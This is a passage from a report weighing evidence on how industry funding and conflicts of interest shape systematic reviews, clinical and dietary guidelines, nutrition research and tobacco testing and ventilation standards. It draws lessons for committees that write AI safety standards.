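A systematic review collects and assesses all the studies on a question, and its authors decide what those studies mean together. Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews*, by Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), compares reviews with and without financial ties to drug or device companies. It draws on ten earlier studies covering about 1,000 reviews.

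Reviews with such ties reached favourable conclusions 1.98 times as often as the others (1.26 to 3.11), but Hansen and colleagues found no clear difference in the reviews' numerical results. The relative risk of a statistically favourable result was 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14), and in a small comparison of 14 closely matched reviews, the size of the treatment effect did not differ significantly.

Authors with company ties may well see the same numbers as other authors and describe them more favorably. That would fit the weaker match between results and conclusions in company-funded trials. But the evidence about results comes from just two studies, and Hansen and colleagues leave open whether the results themselves differ.

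Confounding is a problem here too. It was the main reason Hansen and colleagues judged eight of the ten studies they included to be at high risk of bias. But two studies that matched otherwise similar reviews found much the same tilt in conclusions, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

Unlike company-funded trials, the reviews with financial ties also tended to use poorer methods, so an ordinary quality check might catch some of the problems. Such ties remain fairly common. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews of interventions* covers reviews on six common diagnoses. Excluding reviews from China, 22% of those from 2019 had an author who declared a personal financial conflict, compared with 23% in 2010.

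This evidence is more relevant to safety standards than the trial data. Committees that write safety standards rarely run experiments. They interpret other people's results and turn them into requirements, and the reviews with conflicts of interest differed most clearly from the others in how they interpreted results.

### Guidelines and other recommendations

Guidelines are even closer to AI safety standards, because a committee agrees on a text that says what people should do. In 2020, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues published *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* with Cochrane. For guidelines and three other types of document, they compared how often each type recommended a drug or device when the people behind it did or didn't have financial conflicts of interest.

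| Type of document | Evidence | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 studies, 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 studies, 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces, such as editorials | 4 studies, 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 4 studies, 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
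| All four types together | The studies above | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The evidence on guidelines alone is inconclusive. The interval allows for guidelines with conflicts of interest being anywhere from slightly less likely to 69% more likely than other guidelines to recommend a product. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites the same estimate and also describes the extent of the influence as uncertain, although its authors often criticise guidelines for their conflicts.

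Only the combined estimate has a confidence interval that excludes 1 (no association), and Nejstgaard and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance. Fifteen of their 21 studies were also at risk of confounding, for example because they compared documents about different drugs. All four separate estimates point the same way, so an effect on guidelines seems more likely than not, but nobody has measured its size precisely. The estimates also cover financial conflicts in general, including an author's consulting fees, so they don't isolate the effect of a company paying for the guideline itself.

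The evidence is thin partly because guidelines without conflicts are hard to find. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 53% of their authors had ties to industry. Only two guidelines had no conflicted author. Just one of the 45 contained any statement about conflicts, so a researcher who relied on published declarations would have put nearly all of them in the wrong group. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller, because the "independent" group includes many guidelines written by people with ties.

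Money may not be the strongest interest on a guideline committee. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors recommended routine breast cancer screening about twice as often as those without one. But the comparison covered only 12 guidelines, and the interval for the ratio (0.92 to 4.77) includes no difference. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* shows a similar pattern. When the lead contact was a clinician, 12 of 19 conclusions favoured screening, compared with 13 of 40 when that person worked outside clinical medicine, for instance in public health. Conclusions were favourable in 6 of 8 cases where authors declared a financial interest, and in 10 of 32 where they declared none.

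Clinicians may favour screening because they know more about it. But the numbers are some evidence that a committee free of company money could still favour its members' own line of work, as a committee of professional AI auditors might favour more auditing.

### Eli Lilly and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign

Two disputed guidelines show what these averages leave out. The earlier one concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Eli Lilly's drug Xigris for the sickest sepsis patients, based on a single large trial. Its outside advisers had split evenly on whether to approve the drug. Lilly had hoped for sales of at least $1 billion a year. Five years later, annual sales were only $200 million, according to an NPR report carried by KPBS (2006).

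*Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures* (Eichacker and Natanson, 2008) describes how Lilly responded. Eichacker and Natanson were doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and they had first made their case with a colleague, Robert Danner, in *Surviving sepsis* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2006). They were not neutral about the drug, since Eichacker had been one of the advisers who voted against approval.

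Lilly hired a public relations firm, Belsito and Company, to improve sales of Xigris. The firm spread the message that hospitals were rationing the drug because of its price, and Lilly gave $1.8 million to a task force on the ethics of rationing, according to the 2006 article, as quoted by Rampton on the website PR Watch. The marketing plan also included the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which was meant to raise awareness of sepsis and build momentum for treatment guidelines.

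The campaign's organisers announced it at a European medical meeting in 2002. A committee of experts began work on the guidelines in June 2003 and published them in March 2004. Lilly provided more than 90% of the $861,000 in grants for the campaign and the guidelines, which the published text disclosed. The Associated Press reported in October 2006 that about a fifth of the 46 authors had acknowledged taking money from Lilly for speaking, consulting or research.

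The guidelines gave Xigris one of the highest available ratings. Eichacker and Natanson blame this partly on a grading system that didn't account for how controversial a treatment was. They also point out that a supplement published eight months later didn't mention new trial data that raised further doubts about the drug's benefits and confirmed that it could cause serious bleeding.

The campaign then included Xigris in one of two "bundles", sets of treatments that hospitals could use to measure their performance and that insurers might eventually use to decide payment. Lilly also helped pay for this phase. A hospital that skipped the drug might score badly, so the company now had more at stake than doctors' opinions.

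Lilly said it had funded the initiative but denied any role in the guidelines' content. Phil Dellinger, who helped lead the committee, told the Associated Press that academics had warned Lilly against taking a leading role. He said the company agreed to give arm's-length grants to professional societies, which then worked independently. John Marshall, a surgeon at the International Sepsis Forum, said the idea for guidelines had come from the forum, not Lilly, although Lilly sponsored the forum too. Jean Carlet, the committee's co-chairman, said Lilly had pushed to get the guidelines written. He said he didn't think the company had influenced them, but that he "might be wrong".

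At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guidelines, but the Infectious Diseases Society of America refused. Naomi O'Grady, who chaired its review panel, told NPR she believed the guideline "was designed to promote a product". Her panel thought the committee had worked too fast and hadn't weighed the evidence for Xigris properly. O'Grady worked at NIH, as did the drug's three main critics, so her objection wasn't fully independent of theirs.

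None of these accounts shows Lilly changing the guidelines' wording. Lilly's influence is easier to see in the decision to create guidelines when Xigris was selling poorly, and in the effort to get hospitals to adopt them. Honest experts could have given Xigris its high rating on their own if their grading rules rewarded a drug for one large, successful trial.

Lilly withdrew Xigris in 2011 after new trial results. The withdrawal supports the critics' doubts about the drug more than their account of the guidelines, since a committee without company funding could also have trusted the first trial too much.

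### The World Health Organization's opioid guidelines

Lilly's grants were publicly known, but in the second case, the two sides disagree about whether company money funded the text at all.

On 22 May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, released a report on Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. They alleged that Purdue had funded organisations, people and research to shape the World Health Organization's advice on prescribing opioids (Katherine Clark's office, *Clark, Rogers release report exposing Purdue Pharma's corrupting influence*, 2019). The report concerned two documents, one from 2011 that advised governments on access to controlled medicines and one from 2012 on persisting pain in children.

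The most notorious passage, in the 2011 document, described opioids as safe if doctors followed established dosage regimens and added that "there is no need to fear accidental death or dependence", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *WHO formally retracts opioid guidelines that came under fire* (2020). Clark and Rogers also objected to a claim that fewer than 1% of patients become dependent, which they said had no scientific support and repeated Purdue's marketing, according to NBC News' *U.N. agency is accused of helping Purdue Pharma spread opioid epidemic* (2019).

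Purdue denied the allegations, as did a group of palliative care organisations. The organisations' *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019) says the guidelines were "not commercially initiated, funded or influenced". It also complains that neither congressional office had contacted the people and organisations named in the report. These groups were defending their own work, but the last complaint is fair.

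WHO announced in June 2019 that it was withdrawing both documents, and there are two versions of its explanation. WHO's *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019), dated 14 June, cites "an abundance of caution" about perceived conflicts of interest that some of the experts had declared, and adds that some of the advice no longer reflected current science. The version that Clark's office posted, WHO's *Web statement on pain management guidance*, gives new scientific evidence as the reason and says the withdrawal will "also address" any conflicts. WHO repeated this second wording in its formal retraction notice in January 2020.

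The difference matters because new evidence would excuse the original authors, but a conflict of interest might not. In *Statement from Congresswoman Katherine Clark in Response to World Health Organization Rescinding*, Clark (2019) replied that evidence of the risks had existed when WHO published the documents. She is surely right about the notorious passage, since opioid dependence was known before the 2010s. She also asked WHO to investigate how the documents came about and publish its conclusions.

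But company influence is not the only possible cause of the false sentence. WHO was worried, then and later, that patients in poorer countries were dying in severe pain without access to opioids. An expert who shared that worry might have played down the risks in a way that suited Purdue without any encouragement from the company.

Caleb Alexander, a drug safety researcher at Johns Hopkins University who had testified in court against opioid makers and distributors, told Retraction Watch that the documents contained "grossly inaccurate scientific claims" and that WHO was right to retract them. His testimony doesn't make him wrong, but a reader who discounts the palliative care groups' defence because of their involvement has similar reason to be careful with his view.

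The palliative care groups feared that the withdrawal would make doctors and governments reluctant to provide opioids to patients who needed them. In a resolution, the World Medical Association (WMA) asked WHO to reinstate the guidelines until it had replacements ready. A later version instead urged WHO to finish the revision promptly, publish the evidence behind the withdrawal and keep out experts with conflicts of interest.

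In a planning document, WHO (2020) said that the experts revising the guidelines would follow a conflict-of-interest policy in force since 2014, two years after it published the later of the withdrawn texts. The new guideline on chronic pain in children is far more restrictive and reserves opioids for those near the end of life, as indicated by the headline of Pain News Network's *WHO Guideline Only Recommends Opioids for Children Who Are Dying*. It's hard to say how much of that change came from removing Purdue's alleged influence, because WHO had also brought in new experts and had years of additional research to consider.

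## Is the effect as strong in nutrition research?

On a few commercially sensitive questions, such as whether sugary drinks cause weight gain, the results of industry-funded and independent nutrition studies differ more than they usually do in drug research. Across nutrition research as a whole, the difference is uncertain and could be small. Some evidence also suggests that food companies influence which questions researchers study, and comparing results can't detect that.

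### Large gaps on single topics

*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling et al., 2007) examined 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the study's researchers rated the conclusions without knowing who had funded each article, and a third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions. This helped prevent raters who expected bias from reading it into ambiguous sentences. Only 54% of the articles disclosed their funding. Among these, the main comparison was between 24 articles funded entirely by industry and 52 with no industry funding.

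None of the 16 industry-funded trials reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 independent ones. Across all article types, excluding neutral articles, the odds ratio for a favourable conclusion was 7.61 (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73). Lesser and colleagues describe the industry-funded articles as "four to eight times more likely" to favour the sponsor, but those figures are ratios of odds, as Katan (2007) correctly notes in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* Among the trials, the industry-funded ones were only about 1.6 times as likely as the independent ones to avoid an unfavourable conclusion.

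As with drugs, companies may simply have paid for studies they expected to produce favorable results. Every article funded only by industry was about a product in which the funder had a commercial stake, and the articles varied too much for Lesser and colleagues to compare their quality.

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, examined 17 systematic reviews on sugary drinks and weight gain, which gave 18 conclusions because one review treated adults and children separately. Five of the six conclusions from reviews whose authors had food industry ties were that the evidence didn't establish a link, compared with two of the 12 from reviews without such ties. The relative risk is 5.0, but the confidence interval is wide (1.29 to 19.34) because there were so few reviews.

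Only one of the reviews with ties found a link. Its declared tie was to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which, judging by its name, had little reason to defend sugary drinks. Companies directly funded four of the six reviews with ties. Three of those four included a statement that the company had no role in choosing or assessing the studies or interpreting the results, and at least two of those three still found no clear link.

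A gap like this doesn't show which side is biased. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues concede that independent researchers may also be prejudiced, but they point to large later trials in children that support a link with weight gain. Lesser and colleagues give a more general reason to worry about money in particular. Some scientists build careers on a theory and others on refuting it, so personal biases should roughly cancel out over time, whereas a funder's interest always favors the same side. That seems right when scientists disagree, but less so if most independent researchers in a field already distrust the product.

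The pattern is similar for artificial sweeteners. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) report in *Correction* that 18 of 22 reviews by authors with food-industry ties reached favourable conclusions about the sweeteners' effect on weight, compared with one of nine reviews by authors without such ties.

### An uncertain average

Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, combined eight earlier reports, including the one by Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues. Together the reports covered 340 studies. Industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often as others (0.99 to 1.72). This is almost the same as the 1.34 for conclusions in drug studies, but the estimate is much less precise, and its interval just includes no difference.

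The health researcher Aaron Carroll thought Chartres and colleagues had leaned towards finding bias. They wrote that their findings "suggest but do not establish" a relationship, whereas in The Incidental Economist's *It’s the systematic review everyone who writes about food has been waiting for*, he would have reported only that there was no statistically significant one. Their wording is reasonable for an interval that so nearly excludes 1, but a further check weakens the case for a general effect. When they dropped two reports that covered only reviews, the estimate fell to 1.11 (0.92 to 1.34), and the remaining reports agreed closely with one another. Much of the apparent effect therefore comes from people summarising evidence, as it seems to in medicine. Chartres's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Reducing Bias in Public Health Guidelines*, reprints this analysis.

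There is even less evidence about the results themselves. In 70 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients, 21% of the outcomes in industry-funded trials favoured the product, compared with 17% in the other trials. Nineteen trials of calcium supplements for children can't be used to test for a funding effect, because nearly all of them showed stronger bones regardless of who paid.

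Soft drinks were again the exception. Across 88 studies, the average link between soft drinks and body weight was five times as large in independent studies as in industry-funded ones (0.10 against 0.02 on a standardised scale). Among the randomised trials, though, funding made no significant difference.

Bero, the senior author, argued in the University of Sydney's *Full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016) that results matter more than conclusions, because systematic reviews use only the results. This is somewhat reassuring for guidelines based on a careful systematic review, but a committee short of time may read the conclusions instead.

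### How an average can hide a large gap

Suppose industry and independent funders each pay for 100 studies on each of four topics. On three topics, nobody seriously disputes the answer, and 90% of studies favour the product whoever pays. On the fourth, 80% of industry-funded studies are favourable but only 20% of independent ones are, a relative risk of 4. Across all four topics, 87.5% of industry-funded studies and 72.5% of independent ones are favourable, so the relative risk is only about 1.2.

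In nutrition research, some funders have more reason to bias results than others. A calcium manufacturer gains little by biasing a trial that will probably favour its product anyway, while a soft drink company facing a possible tax has a lot to lose. Competition between funders can also obscure bias in the average result. Lesser and colleagues found an industry-funded article that criticised a competitor's product, and had to count its unfavourable conclusion as favourable to the funder.

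The large gaps found on single topics may be partly due to selection, since researchers are more likely to look for bias where they already suspect it. Results elsewhere are less striking. *Association of food industry ties with findings of studies* (2020) found no clear evidence that studies of dairy foods and heart disease were more often favourable when they had industry ties, though the size of the reported effects did differ. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* reports that a broader analysis by Rao found a 3.2% excess of positive findings in industry-funded nutrition studies, mostly because of research on grains.

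The same arithmetic applies to a safety standard. Most of its clauses may be uncontroversial requirements to keep records or name a responsible person. If a funder cares about only three of 60 clauses, a count across the whole standard will look harmless even if all three favor the funder.

### Who chooses the questions

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas in different fields. In 19, industry tended to favour research on products, processes or activities it could sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018). Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* quotes Fabbri's example from food, where company-funded research typically concerns single nutrients rather than whole dietary patterns.

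Companies have a commercial reason to fund trials of nutrients, because they can add a nutrient that proves healthy to a product and advertise it. They have no similar way to profit from evidence that cooking at home is healthy. Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar at New York University, gives the example of a study that the chocolate maker Mars funded and helped to design. Mars announced that compounds in cocoa lower blood pressure, and repeated the results in a full-page newspaper advertisement (Nestle, 2015). The findings could be accurate and still give readers a misleading impression of chocolate's health effects. A related concern arose when drinks companies helped to pay for an alcohol trial at the US National Institutes of Health.

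Direct comparisons by funder give mixed support. In trials on diet and obesity, industry-funded researchers were much less likely to study eating behaviour, such as portion size or the timing of meals. Industry-funded trials also concentrated on nutrients, but chance could explain that difference, and independent researchers also often study single nutrients, partly because they are easier to test. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero examined 121 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. They found no significant difference in topics, but industry had funded only about 8% of the studies, too few to rule one out.

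Fabbri and others also traced 204 publications from research projects that Coca-Cola and Mars had disclosed. More than 40% were about physical activity and only about 10% about highly processed foods. This fits the suspicion that Coca-Cola would rather draw attention to exercise than to sugar, but the study had no independently funded comparison group.

A biased research agenda is harder to correct than a biased result, because quality checks only cover studies that were done. A committee drafting an AI standard would face this problem if companies had funded hundreds of studies of a chatbot's individual answers but hardly any of its effects over months of use.

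### The sugar industry and heart disease

In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists disagreed about which part of the diet was causing a rise in heart disease. The British nutritionist John Yudkin blamed sugar. Ancel Keys in Minnesota, and Fredrick Stare and Mark Hegsted at Harvard, blamed saturated fat and cholesterol, and their view had prevailed by the 1980s (*The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health*).

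In 2016 Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz used internal industry documents to show that the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, had paid for an influential review of the question. Stare was its senior author, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in 1967 without disclosing the foundation's funding. According to *In defense of sugar*, a study of the industry's later publicity, the review emphasized the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk* adds that the foundation told the Harvard researchers which competing papers it was unhappy with, so that they could address those papers in the review.

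Some historians object that many academics already favoured the fat hypothesis, and that the sugar industry took advantage of this rather than conspiring to invent a theory. The objection is serious, because Stare and Hegsted might have written much the same review without being paid.

The sugar industry's earlier payments complicate the objection but don't refute it. The industry had quietly funded both Keys and Stare since 1944, according to *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*. The grants may have made them friendlier to sugar, or the industry may have kept supporting scientists whose views it liked. Even in the second case the money would matter, because the foundation could get a favourable review in a leading journal by choosing authors who already agreed with it.

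The dispute is also narrower than it appears in popular accounts. Saturated fat can raise the risk of heart disease even if that conclusion suited the sugar industry, so the bias was in how the review treated sugar compared with fat.

### A scientific forum with corporate members

The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) resembles a standards body more than a single review does, because it brings experts together. Alex Malaspina, a Coca-Cola executive, founded it in 1978, and it relied heavily on food-company money. It presented itself as a neutral scientific forum where researchers from industry, universities and government could work on shared problems. Greger recounts in *The Corporate Playbook Behind Undermining Dietary Guidelines* that critics have accused it of being a front group for Coca-Cola and other makers of junk food. Greger is a doctor who campaigns for plant-based eating,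 so he isn't a neutral judge of the food industry either.

ILSI has defended itself by saying that it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and that academics and public officials take part alongside companies. This defence has some merit, because food safety research needs data that companies hold, and bringing all three groups together may be the quickest way to share it.

But a convener can favour its funders without lobbying anyone. Lesser and colleagues suggest that scientific reviews from industry-supported symposia may misrepresent the range of opinion if the organisers don't invite people who disagree with the sponsor. Even if every speaker were honest, a government official in the audience could leave with a lopsided view of the evidence.

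### The American dietary guidelines

The US government issued its dietary guidelines for 2025 to 2030 in early 2026. On 19 August 2026 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, an American nonprofit, asked a federal court to have them withdrawn. The group alleges in *Physicians Sue Government to Withdraw Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026) that the departments of health and agriculture handpicked a "Secret Panel" of food-industry insiders who illegally influenced the advice. *Trump admin's dietary guidelines face lawsuit from doctors' group* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the insiders allegedly came from the beef and dairy industries. The group also argues that the government chose the reviewers without public oversight (Law360's *HHS, USDA Must Withdraw Dietary Guidelines, DC Court Told*).

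These allegations come from a plaintiff that advocates plant-based diets (Mishra, 2026, *Plant-based advocates sue US government over dietary guidelines*). It would probably have disliked advice to eat more meat no matter who wrote it.

The text of the guidelines partly supports the complaint. In *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, Nestle (2026) calls the advice to double protein unsubstantiated. The guidelines also encourage people to eat more foods that contain saturated fat while keeping the old limit on that fat, 10% of calories. If the beef and dairy industries did influence the advice, they didn't need to change the limit, since many people will remember the foods but not the percentage.

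Yet Nestle also praises the guidelines for telling people to eat "real food" and limit ultra-processed products, advice that goes against the interests of many large food companies. Any bias would therefore favour meat and dairy producers over other parts of the industry. It might equally reflect the views of the officials who chose the panel. The government was responsible for the guidelines, not the beef industry, so the case mainly concerns reviewers' conflicts of interest, which public sponsorship did not remove.

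## How did tobacco companies influence technical standards?

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of second-hand smoke published from 1980 to 1995. Authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as others to find no harm, and the published odds ratio was 88. The tobacco figures in Catalog of Bias come from this study, and Bero was later the senior author of the Cochrane review of drug studies.

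The study also shows how funding can make a question look more open than it is. Of all 106 reviews, 37% found no harm, compared with 13% of those without industry links. A committee that only counted the reviews might have concluded that experts were divided. It would have struggled to exclude the industry-linked ones because, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding.

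Tobacco companies themselves also joined the committees. Much of the evidence for this comes from internal documents that American lawsuits forced the companies to release in the 1990s.

### The machine test for tar and nicotine

For decades, cigarette makers used a smoking machine to get the tar and nicotine figures for their packets. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* describes the traditional ISO method, in which the machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. A filter pad catches the smoke particles for analysis. Because the settings are exact, different laboratories should get similar figures for the same brand, and anyone can use those figures to rank brands.

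But people don't smoke like the machine. A smoker who gets less nicotine from a "light" cigarette may take bigger puffs or more of them. When the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, adopted a similar test in 1967, it acknowledged that the test measured what a machine drew from a cigarette, not what any person inhaled.

Manufacturers could also design cigarettes to give low readings on the machine. Small holes in the filter let in air that dilutes the smoke. The holes stay open in the machine, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers. British American Tobacco marketed its Barclay brand, which drew in air through channels in the filter, as an "ultra-light" cigarette with 1 mg of tar, but the figure was 5 mg with the channels blocked.

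A later method, ISO Intense, takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with all the ventilation holes blocked. It draws 110 millilitres a minute, about three times as much as the older method. It still can't measure what a particular smoker inhales, but the holes no longer lower the readings.

The older method came largely from CORESTA, a research association of tobacco chemists founded in 1955. Its members were mostly tobacco companies and state tobacco monopolies. ISO's tobacco committee usually sent technical questions to CORESTA and then voted on the methods it recommended. In 1997, for example, the committee approved a CORESTA method for measuring nicotine in indoor air with only editorial changes.

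In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris employee in Europe estimated that industry made up about 80% of the ISO committee, and advised the company to do the technical work inside CORESTA and then have ISO endorse it. At the committee's meeting two years later, only seven of the 52 people present said they represented a national standards body. The chairman was a former Imperial Tobacco employee who had reportedly invented a type of ventilated filter.

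Some government laboratories wanted a larger role. CORESTA responded by planning to settle its method for testing roll-your-own cigarettes before inviting outside laboratories to help validate it. Those laboratories could have checked whether the method gave consistent results, but they could not have chosen what it measured.

The choice of method mattered more once governments gave the test legal force. A 1990 European law limited cigarettes to 15 mg of tar. Philip Morris had expected the limit since 1988 and led a three-year effort to harmonise countries' testing methods. According to a 1993 company memo, the new method lowered the result for European Marlboros from about 15.5 mg to 14.5 mg, which brought them under the limit without any change to the cigarettes.

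Philip Morris was subject to the 15 mg limit and helped change the measurement used to apply it. Such a limit means little without a fixed way to measure it. The company had a partial defence, because countries used different methods and harmonising them is a normal job for a standards body. According to another company memo, none of the methods was more correct than the others.

Rivalry between companies corrected only part of the problem. At ISO meetings in the 1980s, Philip Morris complained that the tar figure for British American Tobacco's Barclay cigarette was misleading. British American Tobacco replied that people got more tar than the machine did from all ventilated cigarettes, including Philip Morris's. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new test for Barclay's type of filter without changing the measurements for conventional cigarettes, and Philip Morris agreed to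 stop its litigation. The settlement addressed Barclay's advantage but not the undermeasurement of tar from other ventilated cigarettes, which benefited both companies.

Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, disputes the claim that the industry developed the method alone, and complains that critics rely on a few selective quotations from company memos. Both points have some merit, since a US government agency had its own version of the test, and employees may exaggerate their influence when they write to their bosses. But anyone can see the method's main weakness without the memos by comparing the machine's settings with the way people smoke.

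### The American ventilation standard

ASHRAE, an American society of heating and ventilation engineers, publishes Standard 62, which sets how much fresh air buildings need. Building codes often incorporate it, which gives it the force of law. Tobacco companies cared about the standard because it could make it expensive for building owners to allow smoking indoors, and owners might then ban smoking.

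| Version | Treatment of smoking | What tobacco companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Two to five times as much ventilation where people could smoke | Objected after publication and blocked its wider adoption |
| 1989 | No separate rates for most buildings; allowed for "a moderate amount of smoking" | Attended meetings and commented on drafts |
| 1996 draft | Assumed no smoking and considered health risks | Organised comments and pressed ASHRAE's board to intervene |
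| 1999 | Assumed no smoking, with an accidental exception for places such as bars and casinos | Appealed and lost |

The 1981 version surprised the industry. Philip Morris calculated that it would double the cost of heating and cooling areas where people smoked. The company couldn't change the published text, so it tried to influence the bodies that would put it into effect. In 1983 it persuaded an organisation that wrote model building codes to reject the standard. Objections from tobacco companies and a formaldehyde trade group also kept the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves national standards, from accepting it.

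ASHRAE then started over, and its 1989 version required 20 cubic feet of fresh air per minute for each person in an office, whether or not anyone smoked there. Owners could therefore no longer lower their ventilation requirement by banning smoking. The committee had also aimed to control the smell of smoke rather than the disease it causes.

Richard Daynard, a law professor who campaigned against smoking, had asked to address the committee but got no reply. Its chairman, who worked for the equipment maker Honeywell, later explained that the tobacco industry was too politically powerful to resist and that Daynard would have made consensus impossible. Daynard appealed to ASHRAE and lost. ANSI first upheld his appeal, then reversed its decision two months later after consulting ASHRAE but not Daynard. The published foreword included a caveat that the standard couldn't prevent all harm from tobacco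 smoke, but the foreword wasn't part of the standard.

The industry fared worse in the early 1990s, when Gene Tucker, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), became chairman and chose a committee with a mix of interests and expertise. The industry still had at least one representative on the committee, and other people with industry ties took part as liaisons from related committees or as non-voting members of subgroups.

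Philip Morris also planned to fund a study of how comfortable people felt at moderate levels of smoking. In a 1995 presentation, the company explained why it had chosen a particular university researcher, who was influential in ASHRAE and was also advising the federal workplace safety agency on its own rule. The study's question favoured the company whatever the answer, because it treated smoke as a matter of comfort.

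The industry's allies also alleged a conflict of interest. In 1995 a congressman wrote to the EPA, accusing it of using Tucker's position to regulate indoor air illegally. Philip Morris's files contained a draft letter for a different congressman, with some identical passages. The agency's inspector general found no wrongdoing but said Tucker's role had created an appearance of undue involvement.

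When ASHRAE published the smoke-free draft in 1996, Philip Morris gave potential allies a 239-page briefing book with instructions for objecting. ASHRAE received nearly 9,000 comments, an unusually high number. In July 1997, a tobacco industry consultant proposed moving the standard to a procedure that let anyone suggest changes at any time. ASHRAE's board agreed, 24 to 0, which meant withdrawing the draft. A Philip Morris employee who had lobbied board members called the vote a "major victory".

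The unanimous vote probably had other causes too. Some engineers feared lawsuits if the standard promised healthy air, and according to the employee's account, members were alarmed about the EPA's role. But the industry had encouraged both worries, so its influence is hard to separate from the engineers' own views.

The victory didn't last, because the drafting committee used the new procedure to remove the sentence about moderate smoking. The 1999 version was otherwise written on the assumption that nobody smoked indoors. Philip Morris appealed to ANSI twice without success. It also helped set up a coalition of hospitality businesses and unions to take part in ASHRAE's work, and the National Restaurant Association submitted comments after meeting with the company.

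In 2002 the industry's allies were still asking for separate rules for restaurants, bars and casinos. ACHR News' *Proposed 62.1P Standard Avoids ETS Odors And Health In Nonsmoking Spaces* (2002) reported that ASHRAE planned to limit its future standard to smoke-free spaces and put advice on smoking areas in a separate publication. The standard would not address the smell or health effects of tobacco smoke.

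Over two decades, the companies delayed a smoke-free standard but couldn't prevent one. They faced little organised opposition for most of that time. ASHRAE's meetings were open, but the large health organisations mostly stayed away until 2001, when the American Medical Association obtained a vote. Much of the industry's advantage came from having people who could follow years of technical meetings. AI standards experts describe the same imbalance today.

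### The Center for Indoor Air Research

Tobacco companies also funded research through organisations that appeared independent, such as the Center for Indoor Air Research, which they created in the 1980s. Its 1990 pamphlet, *Supported Studies*, describes how a board of scientific advisers helped set the Center's research agenda. One adviser was an associate dean at Harvard's school of public health.

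Tobacco executives could approve some projects through a separate process, without the advisers' scientific review. The Center's board therefore had less control than its distinguished membership suggested.

The Center's defenders argued that public funders were short of money, that industry grants had produced good science, and that government funding could also introduce bias. All of this may be true, but it doesn't explain why some projects had to bypass the Center's reviewers.

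The Center funded the 16 Cities Study, which compared people's exposure to smoke at work and at home. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* traces its origins to a 1991 research plan by the industry's lobbying group. The plan's stated aim was to encourage a ventilation standard and discourage a smoking ban. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, add that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds originated the study and had substantial control throughout. (This is Richard Barnes, not Deborah.)

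Barnes and colleagues criticized the study for combining workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't, a criticism that is more useful here than the question of who controlled the analysis. Suppose exposure is 0 in smoke-free offices, 10 in smoky ones and 7 in smokers' homes. If half of the offices are smoke-free, the average office scores 5, and work looks safer than home, even though the smoky offices are worse. Averaging can hide this without anyone inventing a measurement. In Barnes and colleagues' own analysis, smoke-free policies would halve total exposure even for people who lived with smokers.

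### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Litigation settlements forced the Center and two similar American bodies to close in the late 1990s. In September 2017 Philip Morris International, which those settlements didn't bind, launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and promised it about $1 billion over 12 years. Derek Yach, a former head of the World Health Organization's tobacco programme, led the Foundation. He had also co-written the cigarette-test criticism that Baker was answering. Malone, a nursing scholar, described the reaction among tobacco-control workers as "gut-punched disappointment".

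The Foundation argued that its rules made it independent, and on paper they were fairly complete. Tobacco Asia's *PMI Supports, WHO Opposes Smoke-Free Initiative* explains that the rules barred the company from governing the Foundation or influencing its strategy and grants. The Foundation would set its own research agenda, own its data and publish freely.

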